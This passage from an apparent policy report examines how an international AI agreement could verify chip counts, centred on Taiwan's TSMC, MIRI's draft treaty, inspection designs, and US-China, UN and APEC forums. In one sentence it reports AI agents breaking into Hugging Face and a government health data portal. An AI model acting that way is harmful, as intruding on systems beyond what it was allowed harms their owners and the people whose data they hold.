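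None of these approvals depended on whether the two Koreas recognised each other. An AI agreement could face the same kind of obstacle. If verifiers wanted to re-run a sample of a Chinese data centre's work on their own servers, they might have to bring in advanced chips that American export controls keep out of China. The American licensing office could then delay the inspectors' equipment even after the United States had signed the agreement. The parties would do better to write the exemptions into the agreement, with a list of approved equipment, than to apply for them before each visit.

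### What the Korean cases imply for data centres

The 1992 and 2018 agreements differed in four ways that would also matter for AI.

| | Nuclear inspections, 1992 | Guard posts, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seoul wanted 56 inspections a year on each side, including military bases | Eleven listed posts on each side, on a single day |
| Reciprocity | Pyongyang offered one complex in exchange for all American bases | Equal numbers of posts and inspectors |
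| Secrecy | Working nuclear plants and military bases | Mostly demolished posts, with closed areas underground |
| Ease of reversal | A host cannot take back what inspectors have learned | The North could rebuild within months |

The 2018 checks were possible because their scope was small, and an AI agreement could likewise start with a few data centres listed in an annex. But inspecting eleven posts gave no information about the other 149, and chips are much easier to move than guard posts. A trial would test the procedures for crossing, escorting and reporting. To verify a limit on the total number of chips, the parties would have to extend inspections to all large sites, and they should agree on a timetable for this before the trial. The Koreas had agreed to remove every guard post eventually, but the inspections stopped with the trial.

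Equal numbers of inspections are easy to defend in public, but they suit data centres less well than guard posts. If one country has five times as many large data centres as another, ten visits to each cover very different shares of their chips. Sites that a foreign power controls are more like the American bases than the guard posts. Seoul could not open those bases without Washington's consent, and a government hosting another country's military computers could not promise access to them on its own. The parties would need a rule for such sites from the start, because in Korea the disagreement over the bases alone took up much of a year.

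Working data centres resemble Yongbyon more than a demolished guard post, because they hold customers' data and the models that companies most want to protect. Operators will also want to keep some rooms closed, and an inspector who accepts that a locked hall contains only batteries has learned about as much as the soldiers who were told about water tanks. An agreement could let the operator keep a room closed if inspectors can measure the electricity and cooling that go into it. If the operator refuses that too, inspectors should record the room as unverified. The 2018 teams apparently reported the gap, but their government announced complete success, so inspectors should send their findings to all the parties before anyone makes an announcement.

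The two Koreas had made equal cuts, but the North could reverse its cuts much more easily once the agreement ended. Yu estimated that the North could restore its posts in two or three months, because the underground parts had survived, while the South would need until 2033 and 150 billion won, about $109 million, to rebuild its large concrete ones. Similarly, if an AI agreement required states to destroy chips in data centres, a country that makes its own chips could replace them sooner than one that imports them. Switching chips off costs less than destroying them, but an operator can switch them on again within hours, so a single inspection would prove very little.

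## A worked case: counting AI chips made in Taiwan

A limit on AI chips is hard to enforce unless someone knows how many exist, and for most of them the count would begin in Taiwan. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) estimates that the island makes about 90% of the advanced logic chips that AI needs, which do the calculating, while memory chips store data. Nearly all of these logic chips come from TSMC, which is also building factories in Arizona, where one of a planned six was running by May 2026. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of its term, so Taiwan's share may fall. But inspectors who started work in the next few years would still find most of the production on the island.

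### What Taiwan has promised Washington

Taiwan already controls some chip exports, mostly in line with the United States. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to a list of companies that Taiwanese firms need a permit to export to. Liu (2025) reports in *Taiwan puts companies behind China's AI ambitions on export control list* that experts considered the listing largely symbolic, because American rules already restricted the trade. In *A tougher regulatory framework is set to redefine how critical semiconductor technologies*, the Taipei lawyer Shen describes the list as part of a system that also protects core technologies and screens investment abroad.

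As of October 2026, sending AI chips to China without permission was not a crime in Taiwan. Prosecutors had to use other laws, such as those against forging documents, and made their first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers only in May (IntelliNews' *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China*, 2026). On 12 October the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that Taiwan would make such shipments a criminal offence by adding AI servers and the most advanced chips to its list of controlled goods. He cited "quite some commitments" that Taiwan had made in its Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States, but gave no starting date (The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*). Offenders could face up to five years in prison and a fine of about $92,500 (Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*).

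*Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the economy ministry also plans to align Taiwan's regulations with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. It is unclear how closely Taiwan will follow Washington. In June it had agreed in principle, but the two sides had yet to settle the technical limits. A Taiwanese researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) argued in August that Taiwan should examine older American listings itself instead of adopting them all automatically.

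American rules also apply directly to the factories. Under a regulation in force since 19 November 2026, chip factories and packaging firms anywhere need an American licence to transfer certain advanced chips, unless a company with approved or authorised status designed them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that designers can qualify as authorised if they have their headquarters in one of two groups of countries or in Taiwan. The regulation therefore treats Taiwan like these countries without calling it a country, much as the Pacific fisheries rules do with the term "Fishing Entity". Taiwan's economy ministry says the American customers who order the chips apply for the licences, according to a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026).

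These controls produce records that would help with a count, such as who ordered which chips and where the chips went. But Washington and Taipei designed the controls largely to keep chips away from China. Beijing would have to rely on records from a system aimed at Chinese companies, and it would probably ask for changes to that system before signing any agreement.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, appears to be the only detailed treaty text that deals directly with Taiwan. It would ban the largest AI training runs and put most AI chips under supervision. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections, and either council member could veto the body's decisions.

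Under Article VI, the technical body would have new chips tracked from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until they are installed in a declared data centre. Any factory it cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could also cap the number made worldwide each year. MIRI argues, in a version of its notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, that this is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. Most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

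MIRI acknowledges that Taiwan complicates the plan and points to the nuclear inspections as a model. MIRI would encourage Taiwan to adhere to the AI agreement much as Taiwan adheres to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "without having signed it", either through a formal arrangement or by declaring that it is bound and will admit inspectors. However, Taipei ratified the nuclear treaty and signed its inspection agreements before losing its seat at the IAEA, and it has no such earlier commitments on AI.

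### What Taiwan would be under the draft

A more basic problem is Taiwan's status under the draft. The preamble defines the parties as "States", and Article I allows only parties to operate chip factories that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision. Taiwan has such factories, but Beijing would not accept it as a state party. The draft has no saving clause and no article on how a government joins. The legal consequences below are inferences from the text.

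If Taiwan joined as a party, the factories could keep running. Beijing would object to Taiwan's signature, and Taipei would have objections too. Transfers of chipmaking equipment, even between parties, need the council's consensus, so Beijing could block any new machine TSMC wanted to buy from abroad.

If the agreement treated Taiwan as part of China, Beijing would be responsible for TSMC and would have to declare clusters of AI chips in Taiwan within 120 days and open suspected sites within 24 hours of a demand from the council. It has no means of doing either. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory, so each inspection in Taiwan would leave Washington one fewer for mainland China.

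If Taiwan stayed outside the agreement, Article I would deny it the right to run its own factories. The agreement would set a presumption against selling it chipmaking equipment, and production of most of the world's advanced AI chips would have to stop or move. Article XII would alarm Taipei even more, because it lets a party take "protective actions", including military strikes on AI hardware, as a last resort against anyone whose activities aim at superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Beijing could try to claim that an unsupervised TSMC plant fits that description.

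The article forbids using such actions to acquire or annex territory. But Beijing claims that Taiwan is already Chinese territory, so it could deny that taking control of a factory site was an acquisition. The council would review the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so China could probably block a finding against itself. MIRI clearly did not write the article with this case in mind, but Taipei would be reckless to accept it as it stands.

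MIRI suggests that Taiwan adhere to the agreement without being a party. This is the most promising option, but it conflicts with the draft text, because Article I reserves the factories for parties and makes no exception for those who only adhere. MIRI presents the draft as an illustration and expects governments to renegotiate it, and a drafter could fix the conflict with a new defined term. For example, the drafter could define "Party" in the articles on chips to include any "participating authority" that has accepted their obligations, and add that the term does not affect anyone's position on status. The agreement should also exempt participating authorities from military action under Article XII.

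Even then, Taiwan would depend on the two council members, who can amend the agreement by consensus without asking anyone else. Taipei would probably demand that nobody change the terms of its participation without its consent. Beijing would have to agree to all of this in writing, which it never had to do for the nuclear inspections.

### A count with invented numbers

The following example shows what inspectors could learn from outside a factory and what they could learn only by going inside. Its numbers are invented and do not describe TSMC.

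A factory makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. The share of chips that work is called the yield. Suppose that in one quarter a factory processes 10,000 wafers, each with room for 60 AI chips, at a yield of 70%. It makes 10,000 × 60 × 0.70 = 420,000 working chips.

Outsiders might know the number of wafers but know only that the yield is between 65% and 75%. Each percentage point of yield adds 6,000 chips, so their estimate would range from 390,000 to 450,000 chips.

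Counting memory deliveries narrows the range without anyone entering the processor factory. An AI processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, and two or three companies dominate the supply. Suppose each finished chip needs eight stacks and the memory makers delivered 3.4 million stacks to the packaging plants. That is enough for 425,000 chips, so the range becomes 390,000 to 425,000.

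The result depends on several assumptions:

- The wafer count is accurate, and each finished chip contains one processor.
- The yield includes every loss between the wafer and the finished chip.
- The packaging plants had no memory left over from earlier quarters and bought none from undeclared suppliers.
- The plants used all 3.4 million stacks and ruined none of them.

Small changes to these assumptions can move the ceiling enough to affect the check. An old stock of 200,000 memory stacks would supply another 25,000 chips, raising the ceiling to 450,000 and making the memory count useless. If the plants ruined 2% of the stacks, the ceiling would fall to 416,500, below the true figure of 420,000. That loss would contradict the example's other figures, and a real inspectorate would treat such a contradiction as a reason to ask questions. The ceiling also applies only to finished chips. A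 factory with a 75% yield would have 25,000 working processors left over, which it could store until more memory arrived.

Suppose the factory declares 395,000 chips and hides the other 25,000. The declaration is within the range, so outsiders would have no reason to object. According to a table in MIRI's draft, 10,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 would take a little over a day to reach the amount of computation at which the draft prohibits training. The 25,000 hidden chips would take about 11 hours if they had the same speed and worked together. Satellites would probably find them in one large data centre, but perhaps not in dozens of small ones.

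### What entry to the factory would add

Inspectors inside the factory could read the test results for each wafer and check them against the scrap. If this reduced the uncertainty about yield to half a percentage point either way, the range would be 417,000 to 423,000. The factory could no longer hide 25,000 chips within the margin of error.

They could also check the number of wafers, which outsiders in the example took as given. The same production lines may make chips for phones. If the factory recorded 500 AI wafers as phone wafers, it would gain 21,000 undeclared chips at the same yield. MIRI considers finished AI chips easy to recognise, partly by their large memory, but processors still on the wafer have no memory attached, so inspectors would need the design records or a close look at the wafers. The extra chips would also need 168,000 memory stacks, so inspectors might discover them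 later by counting the memory carefully.

The count reveals TSMC's yield, which the company would want to protect. Anyone who knows that 10,000 wafers produced 420,000 chips can calculate it, and the Stimson Center describes the ability to achieve high yields consistently as critical to the supply chain. Inspectors should therefore leave out the wafer count and report only the total number of chips, or even just whether the declared total is correct.

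Inspectors could accurately count every chip a factory makes without learning who ends up using them. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but in late 2024 chips it had made reportedly turned up in a Huawei AI processor. According to Liu, officials in Washington worried that the chips had been meant for another Chinese company, Sophgo, and had then gone to Huawei.

The American regulation of November 2026 is meant to follow chips further. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100 chips, by the conversion in MIRI's draft. American officials expect exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A verification agreement would need similar records, with the same rules for American and Chinese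 buyers.

### Four ways to arrange the count

An agreement could organise the count in at least four ways. The table compares them at the seven points where an inspection raises the question of status.

| | Trilateral agreement | Declaration by Taipei | Contract with TSMC | Count at packaging and import |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The inspectorate, Washington's private office and Taipei's | Taipei alone | TSMC and an inspection firm | The importing states, and packaging firms where needed |
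| What the text calls the parties | "Authorities", or the names of the offices | Taipei chooses its own name, and the inspectorate replies in neutral terms | Company names | States and companies, though customs forms ask for an origin |
| Who invites | Taipei | Taipei | TSMC | Importing states and packaging firms |
| Who admits the inspectors | Taipei | Taipei | Taipei at the border, TSMC at the gate | Importing states, but Taipei for plants on the island |
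| Who grants immunity | Taipei, in the agreement | Taipei, by its own law | Nobody, unless Taipei passes a law | Importing states, but Taipei for plants on the island |
| Who receives the report | The inspectorate, Washington and Taipei; Beijing too under MIRI's rules | The inspectorate and its council | The clients named in the contract | The inspectorate and importing states |
| Who rules on a breach | Arbitrators | The council, perhaps after hearing Taipei | Commercial arbitrators | The importing state, then the council |

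None of the designs removes Taipei from the process entirely. Even under the contract, someone has to let the inspectors into Taiwan, and many packaging plants are there too.

Beijing, Taipei, Washington and TSMC have taken no known position on these designs. The objections below are inferences from how they have behaved in similar cases and from the laws that apply to them.

### A trilateral agreement

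The inspectorate would sign an agreement with Washington and Taipei through the two private offices, following the nuclear model. It could clearly define Taipei's duties and the inspectors' immunities. It could also let American officials take over the count if the inspectorate withdrew.

Beijing would probably object most strongly to this design, because the agreement would look official and give Taipei the standing of a party. It would also dislike the American right to take over. The IAEA signed its agreement with Taipei in 1971, before Beijing took part in the Agency, but under MIRI's draft Beijing would be on the council from the start and could veto the inspectorate's signature. Beijing might offer to sign in Washington's place as the government responsible for Taiwan, but Taipei would refuse.

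Taipei would like the form of the agreement but would not want the reports to reach Beijing. Under Article X of the draft, the technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. China could then obtain the addresses, output and inspection records of Taiwan's most valuable factories. Washington would share this concern, since the records could help Chinese chipmakers and military planners. A special rule for Taiwan could limit the reports to chip totals, but Beijing might then ask for the same limit on reports about its own factories.

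TSMC would worry about its own secrets and its customers' designs. It would want the right to remove sensitive material from view and a promise of compensation if an inspector leaked something. It would probably accept the count if both governments insisted, because it depends on American customers and Taiwanese permits.

### A declaration by Taipei

Taipei could instead declare that it will follow the rules on chips and invite inspectors, which is one of the options MIRI mentions. The inspectorate could answer with a letter, as the IAEA did in 1998, so nobody would need to sign the same document as Taipei.

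This would be easier for Beijing to tolerate, because Beijing could say that Taipei's statement had no legal effect and that the inspectorate was only visiting a factory. But Beijing's representatives on the council would still know about the visits and could stop them. Beijing could also ask Taipei to accept the "one China" principle first, as it suggested in the case of the chemical plants.

Taipei would have the most control over the wording and over which inspectors come. It would probably refuse Chinese inspectors, as it did for its chemical plants. It would object most to limits, including a cap on production, that Washington and Beijing had set without it.

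Taipei can also withdraw a declaration, which is a weakness for everyone else. The 2028 election could bring in a president who opposes it, and the legislature could refuse to fund or authorise the visits. Washington could discourage withdrawal by tying the declaration to the trade agreement, but Beijing would then complain that an AI safety agreement depended on a trade deal it considers illegitimate. TSMC would want a statute as well as a declaration, since it would otherwise be allowing visits under a policy that could change after an election.

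Disputes over Taiwan's status can quickly affect its chip policy. In 2025, according to IntelliNews, Taipei restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its diplomatic office there, then reversed the decision after 48 hours. Its foreign minister later said Taiwan did not want to turn semiconductors into a weapon, but Beijing could still cite the episode as a reason not to rely on Taipei's word alone.

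### A contract with TSMC

Under the third design, an inspection firm would sign a contract with TSMC and similar contracts with the factories in other countries. Georgia and Russia similarly used separate contracts with one company. The contracts would identify the parties by their company names, and commercial arbitrators would hear any dispute.

Beijing would probably have the least to protest about over recognition with this design, since it accepted certificates from private Taiwanese associations for its chemical exports. It would instead object that TSMC is too close to Washington. American officials could give TSMC a strong reason to sign the contract by making it a condition for the favourable licensing treatment that approved factories receive under the November rule. But that pressure would make it harder to present the inspectors as neutral.

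Taipei would have to allow the contract, because TSMC does not own all the relevant secrets. In December 2023 Taiwan listed 22 protected technologies, including chipmaking processes of 14 nanometres and below and advanced packaging. According to the Taipei Times, anyone who steals key technologies and leaks them to China can go to prison for up to 12 years. An inspector who passed production details to a body that included Beijing might risk prosecution, and so might the TSMC engineer who had explained them. A private contract cannot remove that risk, so Taipei would need a law that defines what inspectors may see and report.

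The inspectors' nationality would matter, but excluding Chinese citizens would not be enough to protect TSMC's secrets. In November 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors targeted the properties of a former TSMC manager whom they suspected of giving secrets to the American chipmaker Intel. In April 2026, a Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer from Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment, to ten years in prison for spying on TSMC. TSMC would therefore have reason to care more about inspectors' employment history than their nationality. A sensible contract would exclude recent employees of TSMC's competitors and suppliers, and bar inspectors from working for those companies for several years after the inspections.

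Washington would like the speed of a contract but might doubt that it could be enforced. If TSMC refused entry after an alarming report, the inspection firm could sue for breach of contract, but a lawsuit would take much longer than moving a few thousand chips. The governments would need to agree in advance that a refusal would stop TSMC's shipments of AI chips until inspectors got in.

### Counting at packaging and import

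In the fourth design, inspectors would stay out of the processor factories and count finished chips at packaging plants instead. Customs officers would count the chips again when they reached another country, and memory deliveries would provide a further check.

TSMC would probably prefer this design because inspectors would not see how it makes processors. But packaging is also one of Taiwan's protected technologies, and more than 300 companies on the island cover the entire chain from design to testing. Inspectors would therefore work at a different site but still in Taiwan, and Taipei would still have to admit them, whereas only the import count could be done entirely outside Taiwan.

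Beijing and Taipei would both have little reason to object to foreign customs officers counting goods in their own ports, although Beijing might object to forms that list Taiwan as a country of origin. Washington would probably object most, because the method works poorly against cheating. Wasil and colleagues warn that a state can evade customs checks by making chips at home, and import counts would also miss chips that stay in Taiwan. This gap may grow because Taiwan plans to expand its computing capacity.

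Smuggled chips would not appear in the count either. According to MIRI's draft, smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. Many chips leave Taiwan inside servers, so customs officers would need to open some of the machines or trust the manufacturers' lists. The import count would also have to cover countries other than the United States and China. Taiwan's exports to Southeast Asia rose by 90.8% in the year to May 2026, according to IntelliNews, which attributes Taiwan's overall export boom to demand for AI hardware.

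Checks at both ends of a sale would help. Under Blue Lantern, an American programme for arms exports, officials check some buyers before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Wasil and colleagues suggest adapting the programme for AI hardware. The buyers' governments could carry out the later checks on Taiwanese chips without dealing with Taipei.

### Combining the designs

The fourth design would be the easiest to start, because the importing states and the memory makers could begin without settling Taiwan's status. In the invented example, however, it could miss tens of thousands of chips. That might be acceptable for a first agreement on transparency, but not for a strict cap.

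For a strict cap, the most workable arrangement is probably a contract with TSMC, backed by a Taiwanese law that admits the inspectors, protects them and limits what they can report. The law would provide the permission that a company cannot give, and the contract would spare Beijing from signing anything with Taipei. Taipei would be acting as a government when it passed the law, but it often passes laws about TSMC.

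A trilateral agreement would be firmer, and Washington and Taipei might reasonably prefer it. But Beijing would have to let an inspectorate it helps run sign an agreement with Taipei. Under the contract, Beijing would only have to accept a private firm's count, provided that it trusted the firm and that American factories had to admit inspectors on the same terms.

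## Which AI talks and bodies could host an arrangement

A private firm could count TSMC's chips under contract, but someone would have to choose the firm, receive its totals and decide how to respond to discrepancies. At the end of 2026, no international body does this for AI. Most of the forums that might take on the role exclude Taipei, Beijing or Washington, and the one that includes all three has no power to inspect.

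### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, now have a regular forum. At a summit during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Each government announced the agreement in its own words. Neither Xinhua's report nor press accounts of the American announcement mention inspections, declarations of chips or any other way of checking what the other side does.

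The U.S. and Chinese governments use different names for the subject of their talks. The White House calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says that both sides agreed to use Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry calls it the "China-US AI Dialogue" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Three days after the summit ended, the ministry's spokesman still used the term "artificial intelligence".

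This is a small example of agreement despite different official wording, and the difference has harmed neither side so far. But no government's status depends on what the technology is called, so the example is weak evidence that Beijing would be as relaxed about a name for Taipei. Separate wording also becomes riskier once an agreement imposes duties. A limit on "super intelligence" could apply to systems far more capable than people or to any advanced AI, and inspectors would need to know which.

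Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the first session in the United States in September. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that the next would be on 27 November and that officials were preparing it as part of the two countries' trade talks. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead or what the two sides decided.

The leaders themselves met in Shenzhen eight days before that date. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the rule in two ways. In one version, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, AI may not act alone in "major military actions", which would allow automated decisions in smaller ones.

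No written statement released after the talks contains the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xi said only that AI should always remain under human control and did not mention armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. Checking it would be harder than counting chips, because an inspector would need to see how commanders make decisions, which both armies would be very reluctant to show each other.

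### What the incident channel would need

The incident channel is more practical. In July, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If something similar happened between the United States and China, each government would want to know quickly whether the other had ordered an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either would reassure the other today.

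The two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident or what a notification should contain. VOA asked several American specialists what might count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks that an AI agent getting into another country's websites without permission could be enough. Triolo's threshold is much lower, since it would cover break-ins that hurt nobody.

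Triolo also says that each government would have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents before the two could agree on which reports to pass on. Such mandatory reporting is the most useful part of the channel for verification, because it would create company records that somebody could later check. It may be difficult to introduce in Washington, where Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

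Before the November session, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed a fairly strict system in an agenda republished in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would grade risks, agree on which incidents to report, how fast and in what detail, and set consequences for failing to report. The agenda does not include inspection, but the consequences lead towards it, since nobody can punish a government for hiding an incident without some way of finding out that it did.

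Taiwan could complicate even this channel. If an AI agent running on servers in Taiwan disrupted a hospital in Shanghai, Beijing would want the server logs within hours, and Taipei could order the operator to hand them over. Washington could ask Taipei for the logs through the two private offices and forward them to Beijing. Beijing might accept that in an emergency, or it might object to a foreign government giving it information about what it considers its own territory. Washington and Beijing could settle the route in advance with one neutral sentence, such as a promise that each will pass on information it obtains "from any operator, wherever located".

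### A UN body or a Chinese one

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" but said the United Nations should be central to governing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies by resolution in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research. The other is a global dialogue in which governments and outside groups discuss policy. The resolution gives neither body the right to enter a data centre or demand company records. They could help modestly with an inspection agreement; for instance, the panel could describe which measurements of computing power are reliable.

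A UN inspectorate would have the widest membership, but Taipei rejects the UN's position on Taiwan's status. If the inspectorate followed the UN legal office's view of that status, it could hardly write to Taiwan's economic ministry for permission to visit a fab. The IAEA inspects sites in Taiwan under older agreements that a new body would not have.

Washington objects to a UN role because it disputes that any global body should have authority over AI, whereas Beijing disputes Taipei's right to sit in one. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. An inspectorate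 with worldwide membership would have to overcome both Washington's and Beijing's objections.

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing wanted to base in Shanghai. Under Beijing's general policy, Taiwan could become a full member only if the charter admitted regions or "economies" as well as states, and even then it would have to accept Beijing's terms and a headquarters in China. The United States would have little reason to open its data centres to inspectors from a body that its main rival founded.

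### Building on the safety institutes

An arrangement could also start with countries that already cooperate. Several governments have AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, and the institutes have formed an international network. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, listed its members in September 2024 as the United States, Britain, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the European Union's AI Office. Neither China nor Taiwan was on the list, although China had committed to setting up an institute.

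Belfield proposes that the network grow into an International AI Agency. The institutes would first jointly test advanced models, then agree on safeguards at the international AI summits, and later monitor whether countries follow them. Trial inspections of data centres would come last. Meanwhile, each government would regulate its own companies, requiring them to announce large training runs and report how they use their data centres. Auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared training run.

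To get countries to join, Belfield proposes a separate agreement under which only states whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips. He argues that this is more feasible than it sounds because the supply chain is so concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export controls has between 6 and 59.

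Most of those chips come from Taiwan, which Belfield's list of members leaves out. The import rule would work only if Taiwan enforced it on exports, so Taipei would need some formal connection to the agency. Certification also raises the question of Taiwan's status more directly than counting chips at a TSMC factory does, because the agency would have to judge Taipei's laws, its regulator and its ability to enforce its decisions, and then declare that Taipei governs AI properly. Beijing would see this as an endorsement of a government. Certifying individual factories without assessing Taiwan's laws would avoid much of the problem.

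Chips may also no longer be a strong enough incentive for China. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. He thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right about the gap, Beijing may still want better chips than the H200 and might accept inspections to get them. But it is spending heavily to stop depending on American chips, so it is unlikely to accept permanent inspections in exchange for more of them. Under an agreement, inspectors would also have to count the chips that China makes itself, which they cannot do by visiting TSMC.

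Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, and leaves agreements with adversaries until late in his plan. This order reflects what allies can realistically do together, but it creates a legitimacy problem. By the time China was invited to join, the United States and its allies would have written the safeguards, chosen the tests and hired the staff, so Beijing could reasonably say that the agency was not truly neutral.

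### Pax Silica and APEC

Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025, is more closely connected to chip manufacturing. It aims to secure the AI supply chain, including minerals and chips. Its founding declaration is a political statement with no inspection system. Japan and South Korea are among the signatories. Taiwan reportedly endorsed the group's principles in January 2026 without signing the declaration.

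If that report is accurate, Taiwan's position in Pax Silica resembles what MIRI suggests for an AI treaty, in which Taipei would accept the rules without becoming a party. This would show that Washington and Taipei can agree on a way for Taiwan to take part, but not that Beijing can accept it, because China is outside the group, which is largely meant to make the supply chain less dependent on China. Pax Silica could be a good place to agree on common records for chip shipments, but Beijing would not trust it to verify them.

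The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum comes closest to including everyone. China and the United States both belong to it, and Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei". APEC calls its members "economies", so they don't have to decide which of them are states. Members have already discussed the safe deployment and responsible use of AI. Before the Shenzhen summit, Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of APEC's senior officials' meeting, said they had reached an "important consensus" on AI-related issues, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*.

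But APEC works through voluntary commitments and has no inspectors. Its members probably tolerate each other's presence partly because APEC requires so little of them, and Beijing might reconsider if APEC began to issue findings about chip factories. APEC could still be useful for routine technical work, such as creating a standard form that customs officers from all three governments would use to record AI chips. The form could record the "economy of origin", which would avoid the kind of dispute over what counts as a country that complicated the customs agreement between Georgia and Russia.

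### One body or several linked agreements

Since no existing body would suit everyone, the parties could either create one or link several smaller agreements. A single body could settle disputes between them. If Washington and Beijing have different figures, an inspectorate that both accepted in advance can determine which are right. A body with its own staff can also keep working after the political conditions that produced it change, as the IAEA's inspectors have in Taiwan, whereas two governments that only exchange information can stop at any time.

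Both governments do have to accept the inspectors' findings, but they don't need to belong to the same organisation to do that. Georgia and Russia agreed on a Swiss company while they had no diplomatic relations. Most bilateral arms treaties have also relied on mutual inspection without an institution. Members of a single AI body would probably spend its first years arguing about Taiwan's seat, and applying MIRI's draft would probably cause the same dispute.

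Two linked agreements could cover chip factories in the US, China and Taiwan. Washington and Beijing would agree on what counts as an AI chip, how often to count and how accurate the counts must be, and each would let the same inspection firm into its own factories. Washington and Taipei would agree separately, through their private offices, that the firm could enter TSMC's plants under Taiwanese law. The firm would apply identical rules everywhere and send the same kind of total to all its clients. The US-China agreement would refer only to "all factories that the inspection firm has certified", so Beijing would not have to sign a document that named Taipei or described Taiwan as a separate place.

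The weak point is that Washington would be a party to both agreements, and Beijing would suspect it of tolerating errors in Taiwan's favour. If Taipei closed a factory to inspectors, Beijing would have no agreement with Taipei to enforce. It would have to complain to Washington, which would have to answer for a government it does not recognise. Beijing would therefore want a direct remedy, such as the right to suspend inspections of its own factories until the firm regained access to Taiwan's. That remedy is easy to draft, but one blocked visit in Hsinchu could then stop the count in China as well.

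The Pacific fisheries commission's opt-in letters offer a compromise between purely bilateral agreements and a full treaty body. An AI inspectorate could likewise have common rules for everyone, with separate letters specifying whose sites the rules cover. This would be better than bilateral agreements because the inspectors would belong to neither side, and easier to start than a treaty body because members would not have to settle Taiwan's status first. However, China has not opted in with Taiwan at the fisheries commission, and in an AI agreement the count in Taiwan would have to satisfy China above all.

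### How much the rivalry allows

For now, competition between the United States and China constrains any of these designs more than the dispute over Taiwan does. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said after the September summit that its modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow. In his view, the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, each government has a reason to avoid limits, because the United States would be giving up its lead and China its chance to overtake.

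Chan thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks on AI. But Chan also considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Bessent's comments fit both judgements. In one interview, he said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, and that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

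The dialogue's ties to the trade talks expose it to disputes unrelated to safety. Days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including through data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The summit was friendly but produced no major breakthrough, and the trade truce has a deadline in January 2027. If either side walked out over chips or rare earths, the dispute would involve the same officials who lead the AI dialogue.

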